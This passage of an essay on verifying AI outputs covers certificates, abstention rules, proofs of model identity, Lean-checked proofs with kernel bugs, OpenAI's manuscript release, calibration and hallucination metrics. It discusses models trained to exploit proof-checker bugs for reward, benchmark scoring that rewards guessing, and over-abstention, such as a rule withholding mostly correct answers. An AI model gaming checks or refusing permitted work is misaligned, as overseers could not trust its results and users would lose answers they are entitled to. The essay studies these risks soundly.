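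The experiment is far from a general chatbot. Each task needs its own verifier and, with these methods, its own trained model. The verifier must be an algorithm proved sound, so another language model can't replace it. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a language model used as a verifier may reject good arguments and miss flaws when a subject is near the limit of its ability. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, such a verifier's verdicts were close to chance.

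Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common training method, as a version of their own method. Using a verifier only in training improves the model's average performance, but a user gets the guarantee for a particular answer only if the verifier also runs on that answer.

### Claims that depend on the world

A certificate works because a false claim can't have a valid one. But a model can write a full judgment, with judges' names, numbered paragraphs and a date, for a case that never happened, because whether a court decided the case depends on facts outside the text.

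If a court digitally signed each of its judgments, a lawyer could verify mathematically that someone with the court's secret key had signed the text. She would still be relying on the court to protect the key and to sign only genuine judgments.

For the dose claim, a certificate can prove only that the multiplication is correct. Even a complete and accurate record of the trials used to set the limit would not logically imply that the dose is safe for this patient, because the patient's reaction hasn't happened yet.

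*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies a formal version of this problem, in which the verifier can consult a source but not look inside it. The source, called an oracle, might represent an expert's judgement or the web. Standard interactive proofs don't carry over directly because they assume that the whole computation has a mathematical description. Other researchers have proved that no interactive proof can cover every computation that uses an oracle. Roughly, if the result depends on every consultation, an efficient verifier can't avoid repeating them all.

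A lawyer often has to check every citation in a legal brief. If a single invented case is enough to get her into trouble, and the brief cites 40 cases, she has to look up all 40.

Chen and colleagues show that a verifier can do much less work in two situations. In the first, changing a small fraction of the oracle's answers would not change the result, so spot checks are enough. They think this robustness is a natural assumption for human judgement, which already contains errors. In the second, the oracle's answers all follow from a polynomial, a type of formula that makes them closely related. The verifier then needs to consult the oracle only once, provided that a cheating prover has limited computing power.

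Many real questions fit neither situation. A valid proof in this system shows only that the output follows from what the oracle supplies.

### Answering "undetermined"

Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, proposes that an AI system in a high-stakes setting may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate that others can inspect and challenge. Otherwise it must answer "undetermined" and give a reason, such as insufficient evidence or a question outside its scope. This answer describes what the system is entitled to assert, not whether the claim is true.

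Jülich imagines citizens asking a chatbot whether a minister is corrupt. The chatbot scores how well the public record supports the accusation, and may assert it only if the score is certain to be at least 0.7. At first the certified range is 0.42 to 0.81, so the chatbot answers "undetermined". After a congressional report, the range becomes 0.76 to 0.84, so the chatbot may assert the accusation.

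Jülich supports the rule with a short proof. A system that answered yes or no to every question in its scope, each time with a sound certificate, would be a method for settling all of those questions. If no such method exists, a system that can only answer yes or no must sometimes answer without a sound certificate.

The argument is sound, but "certificate" has a weaker meaning in the corruption example than in arithmetic. The range is for the chatbot's own score, which a mistaken report could raise as easily as an accurate one. Jülich allows for this by making permission to assert a claim depend on a public record that can change. An authenticated search of a court register could be enough to permit the court claim, but a model that cited the case from memory would have to answer "undetermined". Medical authorities would first have to decide how much evidence is enough for the dose claim.

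However, the rule would have made the model that Amit and colleagues trained with plain Transcript Learning withhold about 40% of its answers, nearly all of them correct. Developers could also abuse the rule by narrowing a system's scope or limiting its computing time, so that it withholds any answer they might be blamed for. Jülich therefore wants outsiders to be able to audit these settings.

### Proving which model ran

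According to *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000), every computation can have a short certificate under certain cryptographic assumptions. A language model's answer is the result of a computation, so it can have one too. The provider publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The provider then supplies a proof that running the model with those weights on a given question produced a given answer.

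*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a protocol of this kind for evaluations. The developer commits to a version of the model before the auditor issues a challenge, and then proves what that version scores on an evaluation the auditor chooses. The developer therefore can't substitute a better model after learning what the test is.

These proofs show that a particular model computed an output, not that the output is true. The model that gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday could have supplied a valid proof with each, because it did output each date. The proofs are still useful to someone who relies on a model's track record. A hospital that has tested one version of a model could use them to confirm that the answers it receives come from that version and not from a cheaper one.

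### Is checking always easier than finding?

Multiplying two large numbers is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor a large number, and nobody has proved that there isn't one. The general question, known as P versus NP, is whether two classes of problems are the same. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and P contains those it can solve in polynomial time. If the two classes are the same, finding a solution is never much harder, in this sense, than checking one.

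P versus NP remains open, but for 3-SAT, a central problem, the gap between checking a solution and finding one is smaller than many researchers had assumed. The task in 3-SAT is to make a long list of conditions true together, where each condition offers up to three ways to satisfy it. Checking a proposed solution is quick. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that finding one takes exponential time in the worst case, so that each fixed increase in the problem's size multiplies the time needed. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation, also found by AI, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). A computer can therefore solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time, though nobody has shown that it can do so in polynomial time.

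Certificates would be useful even if answers turned out to be easy to find. Euclid's algorithm finds common divisors quickly, but with the pair 1 and −1 the reader still doesn't have to trust whoever ran it. Researchers already use models to help find results that people then check. For *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 helped produce proofs for an appendix, and the human researchers verified and refined them.

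### Is a certified output valid in itself?

Classical Indian philosophers asked separately where validity comes from and how people find out about it, and for certificates the two questions have different answers. The number 2^67 − 1 was composite before anyone found its factors, so checking them doesn't make the claim true. But once the factors are given, a reader can check the claim by multiplying them, without relying on the model's record, its developers or the outside world, so in this respect it is about as intrinsically valid as an output can be.

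Even when an output can be checked from what it contains, people still need a verifier to find out that it is valid. A reader who does a multiplication on paper relies on her own arithmetic, and if she uses a calculator, she relies on the calculator. If she sees only a green tick beside the answer, she relies on whoever wrote the checking software, and her belief rests on something much closer to testimony than to proof.

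Kumārila would ask why we should trust the verifier more than the model. For common divisors, the reason is that the verifier does only a few lines of arithmetic, which many people can inspect or program for themselves. Researchers can also prove that a checker works correctly. In *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*, Rizkallah reports doing this for checkers from a widely used library of algorithms. That proof depends on further software, but the chain can stop at a program simple enough for people to understand, so nobody has to believe the model by default.

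## What does a machine-checked proof establish?

In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof of the Four Colour Theorem that nobody could check by hand. The theorem holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken showed that if some map needed five colours, the smallest such map would contain at least one of 1,834 configurations of regions. A computer then showed, for each configuration, that the smallest such map could not contain it. This took more than a month of continuous running, according to Duede and Davey in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. There is still no proof of the theorem that people can check without a computer.

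Philosophers disagreed over whether Appel and Haken had proved the four-color theorem or had only run a very convincing experiment. The same question now arises whenever a program reports that an AI model's proof is correct.

### Experiment or reasoning?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that it was an experiment. His argument went roughly like this:

1. The program reported that all 1,834 configurations passed.
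2. Carefully written computer programs reliably output true claims.
3. So the configurations pass, and the theorem follows.

People learn the second premise from experience with computers, much as they learn that thermometers work. Tymoczko concluded that people know the Four Colour Theorem, but only empirically, from evidence about the world. Mathematicians had traditionally claimed to know theorems a priori, by reasoning alone.

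Burge, whose Acceptance Principle lets people believe others by default, disagreed in 1998. He compared the computer to memory. Halfway through a long proof, a mathematician may need a lemma, a smaller result that she remembers proving the day before. She relies on her memory, but "my memory is reliable" is not a step in her proof. She infers the theorem from the reasoning she remembers, not from the fact that she remembers it. If her proof did include a step about her memory, every long proof would be empirical, and mathematical papers would have to include evidence about their authors' memories.

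Burge likewise thought that Appel and Haken were entitled to accept their program's output unless they had a reason not to, such as news that the machine was faulty. In his view, the program went through the configurations as they would have done themselves, only faster and without tiring, so they could infer the theorem from reasoning that the computer did for them.

The comparison with memory can also support the opposite conclusion. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in 1980 that mathematics had always been partly empirical, so the computer had changed nothing. Burge's argument won't persuade anyone who accepts their view, because he assumes that ordinary long proofs give a priori knowledge.

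Another difficulty is that people trust their memories without testing them first, but Appel and Haken had to test their program. Duede and Davey answer that the tests only showed that the computer could do this kind of reasoning, and that the justification for the theorem is still the reasoning itself. But Appel and Haken should not have trusted the program without testing it, so an opponent can fairly say that the test results were part of their justification.

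Tymoczko seems to be right about that, at least for new software. But his second premise understates what Appel and Haken knew. It concerns only the track record of carefully written programs in general, whereas they knew what their program did and could therefore explain why it would be right about each of the 1,834 configurations.

### The neural network and the opaque genius

Duede and Davey call a program mathematically transparent to people who understand the procedure it follows and how its code carries out that procedure, even if they don't watch every step. Appel and Haken could in principle say at any moment which configuration the computer was checking and what stage of the check it had reached. Nobody can describe what a trained neural network is doing in this way, although the procedure for training one is simple enough for students to program in introductory courses.

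Duede and Davey simplify the problem to deciding whether each of 1,834 graphs can be coloured with four colours. Each graph has a point for every region and lines joining neighbouring regions. In their example, a mathematician trains a network to do this, and it makes no mistakes on the test graphs. It then labels all 1,834 as colourable. Duede and Davey say she now has strong inductive support for the theorem but no a priori knowledge of it, because she can't regard the network as having done her reasoning for her.

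Even the inductive support may be weaker than it looks. Suppose the network classified 30,000 test graphs without an error. Its error rate could still be one in 10,000, by the calculation used earlier for perfect records. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake among 1,834 graphs would be about 17%, and a single mistake could leave a gap in the proof. The test graphs may also differ from the 1,834 in ways that affect the network's accuracy.

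Burge imagined a mathematical genius whose explanations are too obscure for anyone to follow. Suppose she has never been wrong. Duede and Davey accept that a strong record could give other people good inductive grounds for believing her, but they deny that those grounds would give people mathematical knowledge. Their view is plausible as a claim about the kind of knowledge people would have, but it doesn't settle how confident people should be that she is right.

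If the genius's first 10,000 theorems were all correct, we could be 95% confident that her error rate was below about 0.03%. A long proof in a journal may well be more likely to be wrong. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, writes in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) that nine years earlier he had stopped trusting many human mathematicians on technical details. Someone who had to bet on a single theorem might sensibly prefer the genius's word to an ordinary published proof.

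But we can't tell from the record where it stops applying. In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy pages of formulas, mostly without proofs. Many were correct and astonishing, but some of his claims about prime numbers were wrong.

An opaque source can still produce something that other people can check. Duede and Davey describe a search, led by Romera-Paredes, in which a language model wrote programs to build cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points with coordinates of 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. The largest previously known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points, and the search found one with 512. Duede and Davey say that a mathematician can easily check it. There are 130,816 pairs of points to go through, so most people would write a short program to do it, but they would understand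 that program.

Duede and Davey extend the idea to proofs too long for anyone to read. If a model writes its proof as a tree of statements in a formal language, people can write a program that checks whether the tree starts from accepted axioms and whether every step follows by a standard rule. This checker is transparent in the same way as Appel and Haken's program, because at any moment people could say which inference it was checking and which rule the proof used there. If it finds no errors, its users know a priori that a correct proof exists, so they also know the theorem is true, without having to understand or trust the model. The genius's readers could gain the same kind of knowledge if she wrote her proofs in this form.

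This holds only if Burge's argument is right, so Tymoczko could still call the result empirical. But the checker is useful on either view, because people have to understand only one program, however many proofs they check with it and however many models produced them. The remaining question is how close real checkers come to the ideal one that Duede and Davey describe.

### How Lean checks a proof

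The computer scientist Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the Four Colour Theorem in 2005, using a proof checker called Coq. Lean is now the most popular checker among mathematicians, according to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026). It combines a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs with software that checks them. Taylor uses Lean mainly because of Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

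Lean treats a statement as a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a procedure that takes any such pair and returns it in reverse order. To check this proof, Lean confirms that the procedure always returns an object of the right type. Longer proofs combine many such objects, and Lean checks them in the same way.

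People rarely write these objects out in full. Instead, they or a model write commands such as "simplify this" or "use induction", which other parts of Lean turn into a proof object. A small program called the kernel then checks the object and should reject it if a bug in a command has made it faulty. The rest of the software therefore doesn't have to be correct, as long as the kernel is.

A proof also needs axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Anyone could "prove" a theorem by adding it as an axiom, so readers need to know which axioms a proof uses. Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another makes objects equal when a mathematician chooses to ignore the difference between them, as 13 and 1 are the same hour on a 12-hour clock. The last, the axiom of choice, lets mathematicians pick an object from any nonempty collection.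 Lean also lets people write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. The file will still compile (Lean can process it to the end), but with a warning.

Readers can repeat the check without relying on whoever did it first. Comparator, a tool listed in the Lean software catalogue Reservoir, does this with two files. The challenge file contains the theorem as the reader wants it stated, and the solution file contains the proof. Comparator confirms that the solution proves the same theorem and uses only permitted axioms. It can also pass an exported copy of the proof to nanoda, a separate kernel written in another programming language. A proof that exploited a bug in one kernel would then pass both only if the other had a similar weakness.

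The check has to be repeatable in practice too. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* advises people to publish their code as a project that fixes the exact versions of Lean and its libraries, so that others can compile it. Compiling a very long proof also takes a powerful machine. When Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of code. His post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), describes how his machine quickly ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For most people, belief in a proof of this size will rest partly on someone else's word that it compiles.

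### Is it the theorem people meant?

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what its author intended. By Fermat's Last Theorem, *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are positive whole numbers and *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a formal version that looks right but is false, because it covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, but nobody could prove it.

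A mistake in formalizing a theorem is more dangerous when it makes the theorem too easy to prove. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone left out the word "prime", the formal statement would be that every such number is the sum of two numbers, which is trivially true because any number equals itself plus zero. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and a careless reader might think the model had proved the conjecture.

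Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, shows how a statement can mislead even someone who reads it. His example redefines the plus sign to mean multiplication and then proves "1 + 0 = 0". The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because 1 × 0 is 0. But the file also passes several of Lean's standard checks, and Lean displays the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0". Comparator's challenge file helps because the reader can write the theorem there with the ordinary plus sign.

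For some theorems the statement alone is too long to check easily. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacked. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The crucial definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena's post mentions no human who claims to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups. The post argues that the system's success in proving the theorem is the strongest evidence that it is stated correctly.

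A successful proof is good evidence that no definition accidentally left a group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and the proof would fail. But the proof could still succeed if a definition accidentally let extra groups onto the list, because the theorem would still be true, though weaker than intended.

### Can the checker be wrong?

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd.

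The disproof was invalid. It exploited a bug in how Lean's kernel handled nested inductive types, as Lean's developers explain in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, which skybrian excerpted on the forum Tildes. Nested inductive types contain collections of themselves, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof. Because any statement follows from "False", the bug could have let the kernel certify anything. The developers released a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report.

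On Burge's view, people who relied on the kernel before the bug was found were entitled to believe its results. The bug was a defeater, meaning that it gave them a reason to doubt proofs the old version had accepted, until they rechecked them with the repaired one. Tymoczko could point out that people learned about the bug from experience, as they would learn that a thermometer was broken. Both views support running the check again.

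Bugs in the proof checker are a bigger concern when models write the proofs. A mathematician formalising her own theorem is unlikely to stumble on a bug in the kernel and come to believe a false result. But if developers reward a model whenever the checker accepts its proof, training may favour proofs that exploit a bug. Years of trouble-free use by honest people are therefore limited evidence of how the checker will perform on such a model's proofs. For this use, the checker has to be sound even on proofs that people wouldn't usually write.

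A fault outside Lean's kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of nonsense that Lean 4.33.1 marked as a correct proof. The security firm found the fault with help from GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model. It affected a function for cutting up text, and Lean's developers have fixed it. The theorem is true, but the proof Lean accepted was worthless. Rechecking an exported proof, with only the three usual axioms allowed, should catch faults of this sort.

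None of this makes a machine-checked proof doubtful in the way an unchecked answer from a model is. If the formal statement is the intended one and the recheck succeeds, the theorem is proved. The remaining risk of a kernel error is comparable to the risk that many careful readers all missed the same mistake in a short human proof, and checking the proof with a second kernel reduces it further.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

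On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The release included Lean proofs for many of the results, and OpenAI promised to add more. According to the notes in its public repository, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the manuscripts were at different stages of verification, and some results without a formal proof "could have issues".

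Roughly two in five of the papers had a formal proof of their main result. Reports put the share with Lean proofs at either 42% or 45%, apparently because they count different things. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gives the repository's own figure, that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof. Xena counts the papers that came with any Lean code, around 45%, but also finds that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. If those cases are spread evenly, about 39% of the papers have their main theorem in Lean.

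The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and an updated citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

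Mathematicians reacted very differently to the release. Michael Douglas of Harvard called it the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the texts were AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, in Chile, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics saw the release as a show of power rather than scholarship and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

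Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, which the company said numbered in the thousands. A reader needs that list to work out how often the model succeeds, though not to check any particular proof.

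### What readers could conclude

A reader who opened one of the withdrawn manuscripts on 6 October had no sign that it was wrong. It came from the same model as the correct ones and, like most of the release, had no formal proof. She could either check the argument herself or rely on the model's record, which was hard to use. Of about 400 papers without Lean code, three were withdrawn, which is less than 1%, but OpenAI had had only a day to find errors serious enough for withdrawal, and more could remain.

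One error also spread through several manuscripts. Alex Townsend of Cornell told Retraction Watch that this didn't surprise him, and he thought OpenAI should have announced the papers with Lean proofs first. If a model relies on its own unchecked results in later papers, a reader who finds no fault in a later paper may still believe something false. In a complete formal proof, the kernel checks the earlier results as well.

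The reader of a machine-checked paper needs to confirm that the formal statement is the right one, that the code compiles, and that it uses only accepted axioms. She doesn't need the model's record or OpenAI's word. According to Xena's post, nobody had yet done these checks systematically for many of the papers, although the post gave no reason to expect failures. Bad prose can't make a formal proof invalid, so it's a poor reason to dismiss a result that has one. Bauerschmidt's instinct to delete a badly written proof from a stranger is sensible when readers would have to work through the proof themselves.

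The reader also has to check how much of a paper the formal proof covers. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, in full generality. Its main Lean theorem is Corollary 5.4. That corollary is proved, and Xena's post calls it impressive, but at the time of the post the full conjecture still depended on the written argument.

A formal proof can also differ from the proof in the paper it accompanies. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, together with Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the one in the paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different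 proofs. The mismatch is therefore no reason to doubt the theorem in the code. But Lean has not checked the paper's argument, which is what people would study to learn why the theorem is true.

OpenAI announced that it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics. Proving this is part of another famous prize problem. After a group of physicists released the Lean code, Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the statement proved is weaker than the prize requires. The official description of the problem excludes proofs that some limiting theory exists if they don't establish the properties it should have. To settle Woit's objection, someone has to compare the formal theorem with that description, since running the code again can't settle it.

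A formal proof also doesn't verify what a company says about how its model found the result. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advised treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results.

People also have to judge whether a theorem is worth knowing. Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant and only one had a Lean proof. Readers don't have to wait for OpenAI to formalise the rest, because Taylor has published instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify results in Lean. The instructions are meant for people checking their own papers, who already know what the theorem is supposed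 to mean when they read the formal statement.

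## Can a model vouch for its own answers?

Most answers come without a certificate or a formal proof, but a model can still support its answer by stating how confident it is, rechecking its work, or giving reasons for its conclusion. This support comes from the same model as the answer, so a reader needs grounds to think that it tends to accompany right answers.

### Confidence and calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about court decisions, 50 with 90% confidence and 50 with 60%. It is perfectly calibrated if 45 of the more confident answers and 30 of the others are right. If only 35 of the more confident answers were right, and still 30 of the others, the model's confidence in the first group would be 20 points too high. The average gap over all 100 answers, called the expected calibration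 error, would be 10 points.

Good calibration isn't always useful. Another model might give 75% confidence for every answer and get 75 out of 100 right. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores wouldn't show which 25 answers to doubt. An average can also hide a weakness, which is the reference-class problem again. Suppose that 40 of the 50 answers with 90% confidence concern famous cases and are all right, while the other ten concern obscure cases and only five are right. The total is still the expected 45, but a lawyer who asked about an obscure case had an even chance of getting a wrong answer.

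Kalai and colleagues explain why pre-training tends to produce calibrated probabilities. Pre-training penalises a model for giving a low probability to text that occurs. If a model were systematically overconfident, scaling its probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so training pushes them down. They reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, a 2023 model, on multiple-choice questions. Its expected calibration error was under one percentage point after pre-training and about seven after reinforcement learning.

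Kalai and Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a calibrated model can still produce many false claims. A model with no information about a stranger's birthday might give each date a probability of about 1/365, which correctly reflects its uncertainty. But if it has to write a date, that date will nearly always be wrong, and the reader won't see how low its probability was. A model that can decline to answer avoids this. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers only what it can look up in a database of questions or work out with a calculator. It says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates.

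These results concern how well a model matches its training text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, a fact is a statement that the source of the documents can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates, in this sense, if it produces statements that Wikipedia doesn't contain. So a model could meet this standard perfectly and still confidently give an outdated dose.

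### Semantic entropy

Another way to get a measure of confidence is to ask a model the same question several times and see how much its answers vary. The difficulty is that a model can word the same answer in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by comparing meanings:

1. They sample several answers to one question.
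2. They put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which another language model judges.
3. They measure the spread across the groups.

If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the spread is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

Suppose a lawyer asks a model ten times which court decided a case. Eight answers name the Court of Appeal, one the High Court and one the Supreme Court. The shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is about 0.64. It would be 0 if all ten answers named the same court and about 2.3 if each named a different one. A measure that ignored meaning would give about 2.3 whenever all ten answers were worded differently, even if they all named the same court.

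Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks. On average, a wrong answer had higher entropy than a right one in 79% of random pairs, compared with 69% when entropy was calculated from the wording alone. The models are now old, but the method doesn't depend on any particular model.

An entropy check would have caught the three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday. Three different answers give an entropy of about 1.1, the highest possible for three samples. But the check can miss mistakes that a model makes consistently. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The answer is one, but every reply was two or three. If nine replies had been "2" and one "3", the entropy would have been 0.33, about half that of the court example.

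The model's software splits the word into pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than individual letters, so the same problem arises every time someone asks. A mistake in the training text can have the same effect. Farquhar and colleagues limit their claims to confabulations, their term for errors that change arbitrarily between samples. High entropy is therefore a good reason to doubt an answer, but low entropy is weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

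### Why models guess

If a model's probabilities contain useful information about its uncertainty, it could output "I don't know" more often. But guessing usually improves its test scores, so developers have a reason not to train it to decline.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its marking guide that answer might still score lower than one containing hallucinations.

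They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect a score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90%, for example, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 80% likely to be right can expect to lose a point by answering, so it should decline. At a threshold of 50% a mistake costs one point, and the model should answer.

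Some school exams penalise wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues want the best-known AI tests to do the same, because they think a few new hallucination tests won't have much effect while the main rankings still reward guessing. They accept that the right penalty depends on how much harm a mistake would cause, which varies by use. They therefore propose that each question state how confident the model should be before it answers, so that the same model can hold back more often on questions about doses than on quiz questions.

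Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent testing firm, makes the same criticism of test scoring but adds that guesses can be useful elsewhere. A programmer may want a model to attempt new code that might not work, because she can run it and find out. A guessed fact is more harmful because it often looks just like knowledge.

The argument explains why developers might tolerate guessing, but it doesn't predict how often a particular model will guess, and that rate varies widely between models.

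### What a hallucination rate counts

In autumn 2026 Artificial Analysis reported these rates on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The 59% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra covers only the questions it did not answer correctly. It gave a wrong answer to 59% of those and declined the rest, so the figure is not the share of all its answers that were wrong. If two models each answered 50 of 100 questions correctly, one with a rate of 59% would also give about 30 wrong answers, while one with a rate of 4% would give two. About 63% of the first model's answers would be right, compared with 96% of the second's.

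A low rate doesn't always make a model's answers more believable, however. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, gives figures for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, two models that developers have since replaced. From these one can work out roughly what happened on every 100 questions:

| | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39% | 16% |
| Hallucination rate | 81% | 26% |
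| Right answers | 39 | 16 |
| Wrong answers | 49 | 22 |
| Neither, mostly declined | 12 | 62 |
| Right, as a share of right and wrong | 44% | 42% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku declined to answer far more often than GPT-5, so it gave its users many fewer false answers. But the answers it did give were no more likely to be right, so users had no more reason to believe them. A model can also get a low rate by declining almost everything. According to Artificial Analysis, the model with the lowest rate on the test in September 2026 was MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, at 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%.

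The test's main score combines the two by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* explains that a model scores zero if it is right and wrong equally often. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, so this is Kalai and colleagues' scheme with a threshold of 50%. That threshold may suit general knowledge questions, but a hospital would want a much higher one for questions about drug doses.

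Other measures give very different numbers. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, it first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% a few hours later. It also lowered the previous model's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. Fortune (2026) found the change in archived copies of the page. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the model's performance. Because 2% and 59% can both be called hallucination rates, a reader has to know what the testers counted, and on which questions, before using either figure to judge an answer.

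### Asking a model to check its work

Asking a model to recheck a doubtful answer often made things worse in 2023. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models solve a problem, review their answer for mistakes and then revise it, with no outside help. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89% after two.

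A model's review of its own answers can lower its accuracy because the model may change right answers to wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 problems right. If its review corrects one of the five wrong answers but spoils one in 20 of the right ones, it gains one answer and loses about five. Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting improvements from self-correction had used the official answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This protected right answers from further changes, a large advantage that no ordinary user could provide.

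*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) attributed the failures partly to how researchers had run the tests. It reported that models could improve their answers if researchers turned off the randomness in sampling and used neutral instructions. Asking a model to find the problems in an answer implies that there are some, so the model may change a correct answer.

There was also evidence that models could recognise errors but often didn't do so in their own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own previous text. Fourteen models without special training in reasoning corrected it on average 64.5% less often when it was in their own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced this gap by 89.3%. The paper suggests that the gap exists partly because people seldom publish a mistake followed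 by its correction, so models have few examples to imitate in their training text.

### What training has changed

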